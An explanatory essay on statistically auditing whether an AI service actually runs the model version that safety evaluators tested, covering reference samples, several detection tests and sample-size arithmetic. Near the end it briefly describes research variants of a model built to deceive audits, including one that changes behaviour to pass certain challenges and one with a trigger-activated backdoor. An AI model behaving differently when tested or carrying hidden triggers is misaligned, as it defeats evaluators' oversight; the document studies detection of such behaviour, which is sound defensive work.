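The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview under the same name. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the weights, had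 completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

So few runs do not prove that the newer checkpoint is better at the attack. If both checkpoints were equally likely to succeed, 9 successes in 20 attempts would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The newer checkpoint also did better in the second simulation, but that result is based on few attempts too. AISI nevertheless describes the newer results as stronger, and warns that later iterations of a model can change AISI's estimates without a new release.

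However much the two checkpoints differ in ability, the name "Claude Mythos Preview" is too vague to identify which one an auditor should sample. To check a claim that users get the version AISI tested in April, the auditor needs reference samples from the April checkpoint. Samples from the newer checkpoint could match the public service perfectly without showing whether the April results apply to that service.

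The auditor also needs to know more than the checkpoint. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for auditing companies that host open-weight models, defines a claim by five items: the model family, the version, the number format, the decoding and serving settings, and the behaviour of the API, such as how it formats requests to use a tool. If a safety report omits one of these, the auditor has to get it from the developer or allow for a range of values.

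### Four sources of reference responses

| Source | What the auditor needs | Can the auditor add prompts? | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the auditor runs | The weights and enough hardware | Yes | Whoever says these are the tested weights |
| Responses stored during safety tests | The archive, with its prompts and settings | No | Whoever collected and kept the archive |
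| Pinned first-party endpoint | An ordinary account | Yes, until the developer retires the snapshot | The developer |
| Sealed copy run on request | The developer's consent and a custodian | Yes | The custodian and whoever sealed the copy |

An auditor who can run the model's weights has the most freedom. *SLICE* (2026) describes collecting 28,000 replies per prompt from each of two small Qwen models running locally. Zhu and colleagues assume unlimited local samples, and their test also uses the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which most APIs do not reveal. But the developers of most leading models keep the weights private, and even open weights can be expensive to run. Wu and colleagues cite a deployment guide for the open-weight model Kimi K2 in which the smallest recommended set-up for long inputs has 16 GPUs.

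A local copy can also behave differently from a hosted one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the paper behind the IRIS audit, compares Qwen3-8B run locally with the same model accessed through a commercial gateway. When asked for a random digit, the local copy gave the same reply all 120 times, while the gateway returned 11 distinct replies in 100 calls. The local software used compressed weights and considered only the most likely tokens.

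Responses stored during the safety tests have the closest connection to the published results, because the tested version produced them. But safety tests rarely produce the data an identity audit needs. AISI's attempts at The Last Ones used up to 100 million tokens each, and ten long transcripts are a poor basis for a statistical comparison. Evaluators could easily collect a few thousand short answers at the same time. *API-TAIL* (2026), another text-only audit, gathered almost 144,000 responses for about $30 in API charges, though from models much cheaper than the leading ones.

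An archive works only while its prompts stay secret. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) released a million stored completions from five models. These are useful for research, but a dishonest provider could easily recognise the published prompts and send them to the genuine model. Even secret prompts become less useful each time an auditor sends them, since the provider can record them. The evaluator can guard against later tampering with the archive by publishing a hash of it on the day of the tests.

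A pinned endpoint has a name that refers to a single dated snapshot. It is the natural reference for auditing a reseller, as in the studies of shadow APIs and gateways. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the reference endpoint is authentic and that its provider is not colluding with the company under test. Both assumptions are plausible when the developer has no stake in the reseller's honesty.

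For a closed model, the developer could instead give a sealed copy of the tested weights to a custodian, such as a government institute. The custodian would run whatever prompts the auditor submits and return the answers without revealing the weights. The auditor could then submit new prompts years later, provided the custodian keeps suitable hardware and software working. The weak point is that someone has to confirm that the sealed file is the one the evaluators tested. Recording a hash of the weights during the tests would allow that check.

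### When the developer supplies its own reference

A pinned endpoint stops being a safe reference when the developer is the one under audit. Suppose the developer diverts a fraction δ of the reference requests and a fraction ε of the audit requests to the same substitute. The difference between the two samples' distributions is then

[(1 − ε)P + εR] − [(1 − δ)P + δR] = (ε − δ)(R − P)

If both samples come from the same endpoint and the developer treats all requests alike, the diverted shares δ and ε are equal and the difference between them is zero. A service that diverts 5% of its requests, or all of them, would then pass as often as one that diverts none, however many responses the auditor collects. If the developer diverts 2% of the reference requests and 5% of the audit requests, the auditor can detect only the difference of 3 percentage points.

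Comparing the developer's alias with its dated snapshot shows only whether the two names lead to the same mixture. Gao and colleagues suggest using an API's earlier responses as the reference. This can reveal later changes, but if a substitute was already answering requests, its responses become part of the reference.

These comparisons can still reveal unequal treatment. If an account in one region gets the declared model and an account in another gets a substitute, the two samples will differ even though the developer supplied both. But to test the developer's claim, someone other than the developer has to control the reference, by keeping either an archive or a sealed copy.

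Evaluators often test closed models through an API, so even an independent archive may have come through the developer's servers. The developer could have served the evaluators something other than the weights it named. This matters less than it seems for a claim about safety results, because the results and any archive from the same sessions both come from whatever system the evaluators were using.

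### Separate data for separate jobs

Many text-only audits score each response by how unusual it would be coming from the declared model. A response is atypical if its score passes a preset threshold (IRIS calls such a response a "tell"). The honest atypical rate, p₀, is how often the declared model produces an atypical response, and the substitute atypical rate, q, is how often the substitute does. The auditor counts the atypical responses from the service and tests whether there are too many to be consistent with a rate of p₀.

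The auditor needs reference responses to train the score, set the threshold, measure p₀, and check how often the finished audit flags honest responses. Each step needs its own responses, because reusing data from one step makes the results of the next look better than they are.

Setting a classifier's threshold on the same responses used to train it can make an audit flag honest services too often. The classifier learns chance features of its training responses along with the model's real habits, so it rates those responses as more typical than new ones from the same model. Suppose the threshold marks 5% of the training responses as atypical but 8% of new responses from the tested model. Using the 5% figure, an auditor who wants a 1% false-positive rate in an audit of 200 responses will flag any service with 19 or more atypical responses. At the true rate of 8%, a service running the tested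 model will reach 19 about a quarter of the time.

Choosing a prompt and estimating p₀, the rate of atypical responses from an honest service, on the same responses can make the estimate too low. Suppose an auditor has 100 reference responses to each of 20 candidate prompts, p₀ is 5% for every prompt, and the auditor picks the prompt with the fewest atypical responses. By chance alone, that prompt will show a rate of 2% or less in 92% of such searches. An auditor who takes 2% as the true rate will flag a service for 10 or more atypical responses out of 200, but an honest service produces that many about 55% of the time. Testing the chosen prompt on a new batch of responses would probably expose the error.

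In its main test, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* scores each response with a classifier trained on other responses, and splits the declared model's responses into three parts, one to set the threshold, one to measure p₀ and one for the final check. The final check covered 218 pairs of a declared model and a substitute. The audit flagged honest service 1.7% of the time on average, but 55.7% of the time for one pair. The worst cases were among 22 pairs for which the part used to measure p₀ contained no atypical responses, so the audit treated p₀ as zero. Checking the audit on that same part would have missed these false alarms because it contained no responses to flag.

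Splitting the data can lower the audits' power. When the researchers set aside another part, which halved the number of responses left for the audits, power at a 30% diluted share fell from 0.85 to 0.66. Power was also 0.66 in a control that halved the data without the extra separation, so the loss came from having less data. Certifying a low false-positive rate takes even more data, often thousands of reference responses.

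IRIS sends the same prompt many times, so it can split the responses at random. An audit that uses many prompts has to split the data by prompt, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. *API-TAIL* therefore calibrated its thresholds on prompts that were not in the audit, and fixed those thresholds before scoring any response from a live service.

### Matching the settings and keeping the reference current

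A difference between the samples points to a substitute only if the auditor collected both in the same way. Gao and colleagues require the same prompts and decoding settings for both sets. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In IRIS's tests, Llama 4 at a temperature of zero returned the same string 80 times in a row when asked for 16 random bits, so a reference collected that way would look nothing like samples from the same model at an ordinary temperature.

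The prompt's wording matters too. IRIS's classifiers recognised six Qwen3 models almost perfectly from eight responses each when they were trained and tested on the same wording. They were right only 50% to 75% of the time when they were trained on the plain request for random bits and tested on disguised versions of it, compared with 17% for guessing. An auditor who disguises a prompt to avoid detection should collect new references with the disguised version.

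Some settings are invisible from outside. *API-TAIL* found that a model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which discourages the model from reusing tokens. A reference generated from the same weights without this penalty would differ from the endpoint's output, so the paper calibrates on references from a range of permitted configurations.

The safety tests and the product may also use different settings. If evaluators tested the model without a system prompt and the product adds one, the reference samples should come from the tested weights running with the product's system prompt. An auditor with the weights or a sealed copy can generate these samples if the developer discloses the prompt. Stored responses cannot be adapted to a different prompt.

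Stored responses also become less comparable over time, because new software or hardware can change a service's answers even when the weights stay the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals do not account for drift in the reference. When the reference is a live endpoint or a sealed copy, the auditor can alternate reference and audit requests so that both samples cover the same days. This controls for changes over time, but not for software updates that reach only the public service.

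*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* recommends rebuilding the audit plan periodically, which is sensible when the reference is trusted. But if the new responses come from the service under suspicion, they could come from a substituted model, and later audits would then use them as the reference. The auditor should therefore compare each new batch with the original archive and explain any difference before replacing anything.

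### Samples from likely substitutes

An auditor can look for atypical responses without knowing which model was substituted. Samples from likely substitutes still help the auditor choose prompts on which the models differ, estimate how much traffic was diverted, and identify the model that replaced the declared one. The obvious candidates are older releases, smaller models of the same family, and compressed copies of the declared model, because they save money or are already running on the provider's servers.

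An auditor can also use such a library to identify which substitutes the audit would probably miss. IRIS paired 17 models in every order. In 54 of the 272 pairs, the substitute's atypical rate was too close to the declared model's for a reliable audit. Many of these 54 pairs were closely related models. Results also varied among compressed copies. Replies from a four-bit copy of the smallest Qwen3 version were atypical of the 16-bit original 35% of the time, compared with 100% for a version about seven times larger.

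One set of reference samples per model name may not be enough. In one experiment in *API-TAIL*, an older release, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 10% of requests in place of Qwen3.8-27B. With 200 requests under the providers' default settings, the audit's power to detect the substitution was 0.69 when the old release came from an outside host and 0.00 when it came from the developer's own platform.

IRIS tested how an audit handles a substitute missing from its library by removing each substitute in turn and retraining the classifier without it. With 80 requests and a 30% diluted share, power was 0.78 with the substitute absent and 0.85 with it present. This is encouraging, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first covers 198 pairs and the second 218. Both exclude pairs that were too similar to audit reliably. An auditor facing an unknown substitute cannot rule out such pairs and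 may be dealing with one.

What the auditor loses for certain is the estimate of the share. If f is the observed fraction of atypical responses, then f = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq, and solving for ε gives

ε = (f − p₀) / (q − p₀)

With p₀ = 5%, q = 75% and f = 26%, the diluted share is 30%. If the substitute is unknown, q is also unknown, but the auditor can set it to 1, its highest possible value, to get a lower bound on the share, which is 22% in this example. In a live test on a stream they had built, the researchers answered 30% of GPT-4o-mini requests with Qwen-2.5-72B, which was not in the library. The result was borderline after 80 requests, but after 240 the audit clearly flagged the stream and put the diluted share at 24% or more.

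### Dividing the budget between the samples

Reference and audit responses seldom cost the same. A local reference response may cost a fraction of a cent, while an audit response can also require a new account, as the sampling design calls for many accounts with few requests each. Let c_ref and c_aud be the costs per response and n_ref and n_aud the numbers collected. If the auditor compares the atypical rates in the two samples, and individual responses vary about equally in both, the variance of the difference is proportional to

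1/n_ref + 1/n_aud

One more response in a sample of size n lowers this sum by about 1/n², so an extra dollar lowers it by 1/(cn²). The best division is the one where a dollar does equal good in either sample, which gives

n_ref / n_aud = √(c_aud / c_ref)

Suppose an audit response costs $0.90, including the cost of the account, a reference response costs $0.10, and the budget is $1,200. The cost ratio is 9, and its square root is 3, so the auditor should collect three reference responses for every audit response. The budget covers 3,000 reference responses for $300 and 1,000 audit responses for $900. If the honest atypical rate is 5%, the difference between the samples has a standard error of 0.80 percentage points. With 1,200 of each, which would cost the same, the standard error would be 0.89 points. Reaching 0.80 with equal samples would cost $1,500.

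The 3,000 reference responses in this example are only those that measure p₀. The auditor also needs the other parts of the reference, but can reuse them in later audits. If several audits share the responses that measure p₀, it is worth collecting more of them. With four audits of the same size, the best ratio doubles to six, but an unlucky reference sample will then push all four verdicts in the same direction.

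The rule applies to audits that compare one overall rate between two samples. Zhu and colleagues rank each served response among many reference responses to the same prompt, so their test needs a large reference for every prompt, whatever the costs. The rule also doesn't help if the reference is a fixed archive. With 200 stored responses and a 5% atypical rate, the standard error cannot fall below about 1.5 percentage points, however many responses the auditor collects from the service.

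## Tests that compare served responses with the reference

An auditor cannot simply check whether an audit sample matches a reference sample, because copies of the same model rarely write identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B run by several hosting services and to their own local copies, with every model set to choose its most likely token. No hosted answer matched the local one exactly, probably because of differences in GPU arithmetic and serving software.

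Asking a model to identify itself also fails as a shortcut. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the answers gave a family and a developer but not a reliable size or number format, and a hidden system prompt could make a model name the wrong family. Comparing benchmark scores fails too, because they barely change when a provider compresses a model. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and an eight-bit copy scored 77.8%.

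Statistical tests compare the distribution of the service's responses with that of the reference model's. Each test reduces the responses to one number, which tends to be larger the more the service differs from the reference.

### Model Equality Testing

Model Equality Testing, from Gao and colleagues, needs only text from the service. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the service and the reference, then uses a Hamming kernel to measure how similar the responses are. The kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same character. For example, "1949" and "1948" agree in three positions, so their similarity is 3.

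The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(y, s)]

Here y and y′ are two reference responses, s and s′ are two served responses, k is the kernel, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both samples come from the same model, responses are as similar across the samples as within them, so the statistic's expected value is zero. If responses are more alike within each sample than across the two, the statistic is positive.

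Suppose the reference answers a question about a date with "1949" and "1948", and the service answers it with "1951" and "1950". The two reference answers match each other in three positions, as do the two served answers. Each reference answer matches each served answer in two positions. The MMD is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

To judge whether an MMD of 2 is large, the auditor can run a permutation test. If the service is honest, it doesn't matter which answers are labeled "served", so the auditor shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the MMD after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original, and the auditor flags the service if the p-value is below α. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original split gives 2 and the other two give −1, so the p-value is 1/3, and four answers are too few to justify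 flagging a service. Hundreds of responses allow far smaller p-values. An auditor with plenty of reference responses can instead simulate honest audits by drawing both samples from the reference, which can give the test more power.

With the Hamming kernel, the MMD is a sum, over every position and character, of the squared difference between how often the two models put that character in that position. A model that answers "AA" or "BB" equally often would therefore look the same as one that answers "AB" or "BA" equally often, because both put an A in each position half the time. A kernel that counts only identical responses can distinguish these two models, but long responses hardly ever repeat in a small sample. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test with the Hamming kernel needed the fewest responses of the five they tried.

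With 25 prompts, ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. Those simulations compared tokens, but most APIs return only characters, which makes detection harder. When it compared characters, the test always detected GPT-4o-mini substituted for Llama-3.1 8B. It detected the larger Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time and an eight-bit copy of the 8B model only 7% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate.

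In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They accepted both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, and flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed at the time. One of the failures shows that the size of a difference is weak evidence of its cause. Responses from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they read like Llama with less randomness, not like a different model.

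### Ranking one response among many

Model Equality Testing repeats its prompts, which a provider could notice. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues needs only one served response per prompt, so the auditor can send 100 different prompts. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The auditor does most of the work on the reference side, generating 100 responses to each prompt from a local copy of the declared model. Every response, local or served, then gets a score called the log-rank. At each token of a response, the local model ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens used. A response made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores log 1 = 0, and one made entirely of fiftieth-ranked tokens scores log 50, or about 3.9. Calculating the score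 requires the declared model's token probabilities, so Zhu and colleagues limit the test to open-weight models. A custodian with a sealed copy of a closed model could also run it.

The auditor then finds where the served response falls among the m local ones:

r = (number of local responses with lower scores + U × number with equal scores) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the reference model, the served response is one more draw from the distribution that produced the local ones. It is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks among 100 local responses, so r is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, however much the model's answers vary, so the auditor can pool the ranks from 100 unrelated prompts.

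The last step checks whether the ranks are spread too unevenly. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The fraction inside the brackets is where the i-th rank would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced. For four prompts, those positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, and ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. At a 5% false-positive rate the threshold is about 0.46, so the test would flag the service only for the second set.

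Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test by diverting between 0 and 100% of requests to a compressed copy of the model and averaging each test's power over all the shares. Each test could make 100 calls to the service. For four-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and MMD averaged 0.21. The averages were 0.59 and 0.50 for Mistral 7B, and nearly equal for Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect eight-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, with average power below 0.1. The rank test much more easily detected a hidden system prompt that made the model comply with harmful requests, averaging between 0.86 and 0.90.

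The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One host left out the space at the start of each Mistral response, which shifted every character by one position and broke the matches that the Hamming kernel counts. The MMD test therefore flagged the host every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD rate fell to 21%. They did not try the rank test against a provider that knew the method and used a substitute model only for prompts where it would be hard to notice.

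### Detecting changes over time

An auditor who wants to check a service every hour needs a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the most likely tokens. APIs that offer log probabilities typically return them for 5 to 20 tokens. These numbers contain much more information than the token alone, but they fluctuate between identical requests because servers process requests in batches and spread them over many GPUs.

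To smooth out the fluctuations, the auditor averages each token's log probability over ten requests in an earlier period and ten in a later one. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and K tokens appear in all, the statistic is

S = (1/K) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

A permutation test then turns S into a p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

The researchers tried the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered version gets a higher score than an unaltered one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking could also detect the removal of about one weight in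 a thousand. Because the alterations were deliberately small, these results are weak evidence of how the two tests compare when a provider swaps in a different model.

The bigger limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. Cai and colleagues' survey of providers in March 2025 found that OpenAI offered them and Anthropic did not. A provider that doesn't want this kind of monitoring can stop returning them.

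*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, presents B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity using only the text of responses. B3IT uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At a temperature near zero, a model begins its response to most prompts with the same token every time, but on a border input the first token varies among those tied. A tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie.

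The effect of temperature is easy to calculate for two tokens. If the first token's raw score exceeds the second's by Δ, and the temperature is τ, the model picks the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

Suppose the two tokens are tied and an update raises the first one's score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and an auditor would need tens of thousands of responses to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%, and a few dozen responses are enough. If the first token had led by a full point before the update, the model would pick it practically every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the update.

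The paper proves a general version of this. For two tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio of a small change δ in the gap is √(p(1 − p)) × δ/τ, where p is the probability of one of the tokens and τ is the temperature. At a tie, p is 0.5, and the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/τ grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time. For most commercial APIs, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. To check for changes later, the auditor sends the same prompts again and tests whether the set of tied tokens is still the same. If a prompt used to alternate evenly between two tokens and now gives the same one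 ten times in a row, the tie has probably gone, since an even tie would produce such a run only once in about 500 attempts. The researchers tried B3IT on 131 endpoints at 34 providers and reported that it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

Both methods normally compare an endpoint's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so they cannot detect a model substitution made before the first check.

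### When only some requests go to a substitute

In a 2025 paper, Cai and colleagues gave an early warning that partial substitution could defeat this kind of test. Their "randomized substitution" attack produces the familiar mixture, (1 − ε)P + εR. They ran the MMD test on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, using an eight-bit copy as the substitute. When the copy generated 20% of the responses, the test's power was about 5%. Its false-positive rate was also 5%, so it flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged one that made no substitutions.

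Dilution weakens the MMD signal so much because the MMD adds up squared differences. The diluted service differs from the declared model by ε(R − P), so the MMD's expected value is ε² times what it would be under full substitution. The signal falls to 4% of its full strength at a 20% share and to 0.25% at a 5% share.

However, Cai and colleagues chose a substitute that is hard to detect. The eight-bit copy's answers were so close to the original's that text classifiers trained on 10,000 examples distinguished such copies from the originals correctly only about half the time, as guessing would. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy on unrelated models. A provider that diverts 20% of requests to an unrelated model is therefore much easier to catch than this experiment suggests, provided the auditor uses a test that can pick out individual responses.

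### IRIS and random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* bases the IRIS audit on such a test. The auditor asks the model for something random, such as a digit, a number between 1 and 100, or a string of 16 zeros and ones. These requests have no correct answer for a model to learn, and language models are poor at producing random output. Each model has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or switching too often between 0 and 1.

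IRIS converts each response into 179 numbers that describe these habits, including how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow which, how long the runs are, and whether the response has the requested format. A classifier trained on labelled responses from the declared model and a library of other models then estimates the probability that each model wrote the response. The score is

s(y) = −log P(declared model | y)

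A response scores 0.1 if the classifier gives a 90% probability that it came from the declared model, and 4.6 if that probability is 1%. The auditor needs text from the service and labelled samples from the reference, but no weights or token probabilities.

The results depend heavily on what the auditor requests. A single coin flip carries at most one bit of information, and even 48 flips were not enough for IRIS to reliably tell apart six models of the Qwen3 family. The best requests for a string reached an AUROC of 0.95 or more with a single response. Longer strings did not steadily improve the results, because each symbol depends on the ones before it. Separate requests provide independent evidence, so sending more of them works better than asking for longer strings.

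If the auditor suspects full substitution, IRIS averages the scores of all the responses and flags the service if the average is too high. For suspected dilution, it counts the atypical responses instead.

### Why a count can find what an average misses

Suppose one in a thousand of the declared model's responses scores 6, and the rest are split evenly between 0 and 4. A substitute scores 6 on 80% of its responses, and the rest score like the declared model's. The auditor collects 100 responses from a service that diverts 5% of its requests to the substitute.

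The expected average score is about 2.00 for an honest service, with a standard error of 0.20, and 2.16 for a diluted one. Honest services often reach 2.16 by chance, so to keep the false-positive rate near 1%, the auditor can flag only averages of about 2.47 or more. A diluted service reaches that threshold about 7% of the time.

Instead of using the average, the auditor can count the responses that score 6. An honest service produces one such response in every ten audits, while the diluted service produces about four per audit. If the auditor flags any service with two or more in an audit, about 0.5% of honest services and 92% of diluted ones will be flagged. The average performs badly on the same responses because the roughly 95 genuine ones vary between 0 and 4, which hides the contribution of the few that came from the substitute. The count is unaffected by variation among scores below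 6.

The count works this well only because the declared model almost never scores 6. If it did so 10% of the time, the auditor would expect 10 such responses from an honest service and 13.5 from a diluted one. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the auditor would have to flag only services with 18 or more, and the diluted service would reach that number about 12% of the time.

Averaging the scores works better than counting responses above a threshold when a substitute answers every request slightly differently. If a compressed copy raises every score a little, few responses exceed the threshold, but the small increases add up in the average. An auditor can run both tests to guard against both kinds of cheating, but has to divide the permitted false-positive rate between them.

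The same choice arises with ranks. Suppose a service diverts 5% of requests and every substitute response outranks all 100 local ones. Across 100 prompts, the distribution of ranks differs from an even spread by at most about 5 percentage points, which is less than the largest gap that 100 ranks from an honest service usually show by chance. But this service would produce about six responses that outrank all the local ones, compared with about one from an honest service. A count of top ranks would keep that excess visible, while the Cramér–von Mises statistic dilutes it by averaging differences over the whole range of ranks.

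### How the tests compare

The IRIS paper also directly compares detection methods, using six Qwen3 models of different sizes, each substituted for each of the others. Every method used responses to the same request for 16 random bits. Under full substitution, Model Equality Testing had an AUROC of 0.993 with eight responses, and the rank test had 0.726. FLIPS, another method that classifies pseudo-random strings, reached 0.9999. When the substitute produced only 20% of the responses, IRIS reached 0.995 with 32 responses and the rank test reached 0.631.

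The differences in AUROC are larger than they look. If the scores of honest and diluted services followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.995 would detect about 90% of diluted services at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.631 would detect about 3%.

The IRIS team ran this comparison on a type of prompt it had chosen for IRIS, which put the rank test at a particular disadvantage. The rank test was designed for a hundred varied prompts with one response each. In a string of zeros and ones, nearly every token is the model's first or second choice, so the log-rank varies little. The low scores show that the rank test suits this prompt badly, but they do not contradict Zhu and colleagues' results on ordinary conversations.

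The comparison also gives no dilution result for Model Equality Testing, and the paper overstates the method's limits by saying that it cannot audit dilution. Cai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both ran the MMD test on partly substituted services and measured its power, which was low against compressed copies. None of these papers compares the MMD test with IRIS on the same responses from a diluted service.

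Every method here did well in the comparison its own developers ran. Zhu and colleagues found that the rank test usually beat MMD, and the developers of log-probability tracking found that theirs beat MMD on tiny changes. These results are compatible because each team tested a different kind of substitution with different prompts. An auditor should choose a test based on the access available and the substitutions that seem likely, then try it on known substitutes before using it on a real service.

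### The choice of prompts

*Trust from afar*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how many queries an auditor needed to detect fine-tuned, compressed and deliberately deceptive variants of a trusted reference model, GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The choice of prompts mattered more than how the model had been changed. One variant switched its behaviour to pass challenges made of a single repeated token, but one mixed challenge exposed it. Another contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes a particular trigger. It passed every ordinary set of prompts but failed on the first prompt designed with the trigger in mind.

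The exact query counts may not carry over to models thousands of times larger, but for models of any size, a test can detect a substitution only on prompts where the substitute behaves differently from the declared model. If the auditor sends no such prompts, collecting more responses to the same prompts will not help.

The prompts that best distinguish one model from another can also be the easiest to recognise as a test, since few customers ask for 16 random bits 80 times. WildChat prompts are harder to single out, but each response provides less information. An auditor could use both kinds. If a service passed on random strings but failed on ordinary conversation, that difference would itself be suspicious.

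The safety questions themselves are a natural choice of prompts for checking a claim about safety testing, and the evaluators may already have the declared model's answers on file. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), two of them at AISI, collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They scored each answer as a pass or fail, for example by whether the model refused a harmful request, and used each model's pattern of results as its fingerprint.

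A test of the fingerprint queried 16 endpoints again with 500 selected questions and matched each endpoint to the stored pattern it agreed with most. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two catalogue entries that appeared to serve the same weights, which was the correct result. Overall scores would have been less informative. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so similar in ability that a 40-question test could not separate them on any benchmark, yet the two models in each of these pairs typically disagreed on about 1,050 individual questions.

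Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a match as evidence that an endpoint still behaves like the model that was evaluated, not proof that it has the same weights. For someone relying on safety results, evidence of similar behaviour on the safety questions may be more useful than proof of identical weights. But the experiment tested whole endpoints, not services that diverted a small share of requests, and the questions come from public benchmarks that a provider could recognise.

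*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out a provider switching models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each response to a particular model.

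## How many requests reveal a small diluted share

An audit needs more requests when the diluted share is small and when the substitute's responses are hard to recognise. In the running example, the auditor wants a 95% chance of detecting a 5% share, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That can take anywhere from 59 to more than 1,700 requests, depending on how well the test separates the two models. These figures are for independent requests, so an auditor who sends several from each account has to multiply them by the design effect.

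### Perfect recognition

Suppose the test recognises every response from the substitute and never flags one from the declared model. A single recognised response then refutes a claim that the declared model answers every request. Each request reaches the declared model with probability 1 − ε, so an audit of m requests misses the dilution with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 95% power this can be at most 0.05, which gives

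m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

The auditor needs 29 requests to catch a 10% share, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. These numbers don't depend on total traffic, so 59 requests are enough to catch a 5% share whether the service answers ten thousand requests a day or ten million.

For small shares, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so m is roughly 3/ε. By the same approximation, which statisticians call the "rule of three", if n requests reveal no substitute, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the diluted share is below 3/n.

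Financial auditors use the same calculation to check whether a company follows its own controls, such as stamping each paid invoice. They call it discovery sampling. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, AICPA, defines this as finding the sample size that gives a stated probability of observing at least one occurrence. At a 5% risk of error and with no deviations expected, the guide's table gives a sample size of 149 items to rule out a deviation rate of 2%, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, based on a later edition of the guide, gives an upper limit of 1.0% on the deviation rate when 300 items show no deviations. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), written for audits under the US housing department's inspector general, gives slightly larger samples of 64 items for 5% and 32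 for 10%, and rounds them up to 65 and 35.

An auditor who expects the service to be honest can save requests by sending them in stages, with the limits for each stage set beforehand. One plan in the AICPA guide is designed to rule out a 5% deviation rate with a 10% risk of error. The auditor stops after 50 items if none deviates, and otherwise continues to a total of 101, 152 or at most 203 items. The guide's single-stage plan for the same purpose uses 77 items and allows one deviation. If the true rate is 0.5%, the staged audit ends after the first 50 items 78% of the time.

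### Substitutes that sometimes pass as genuine

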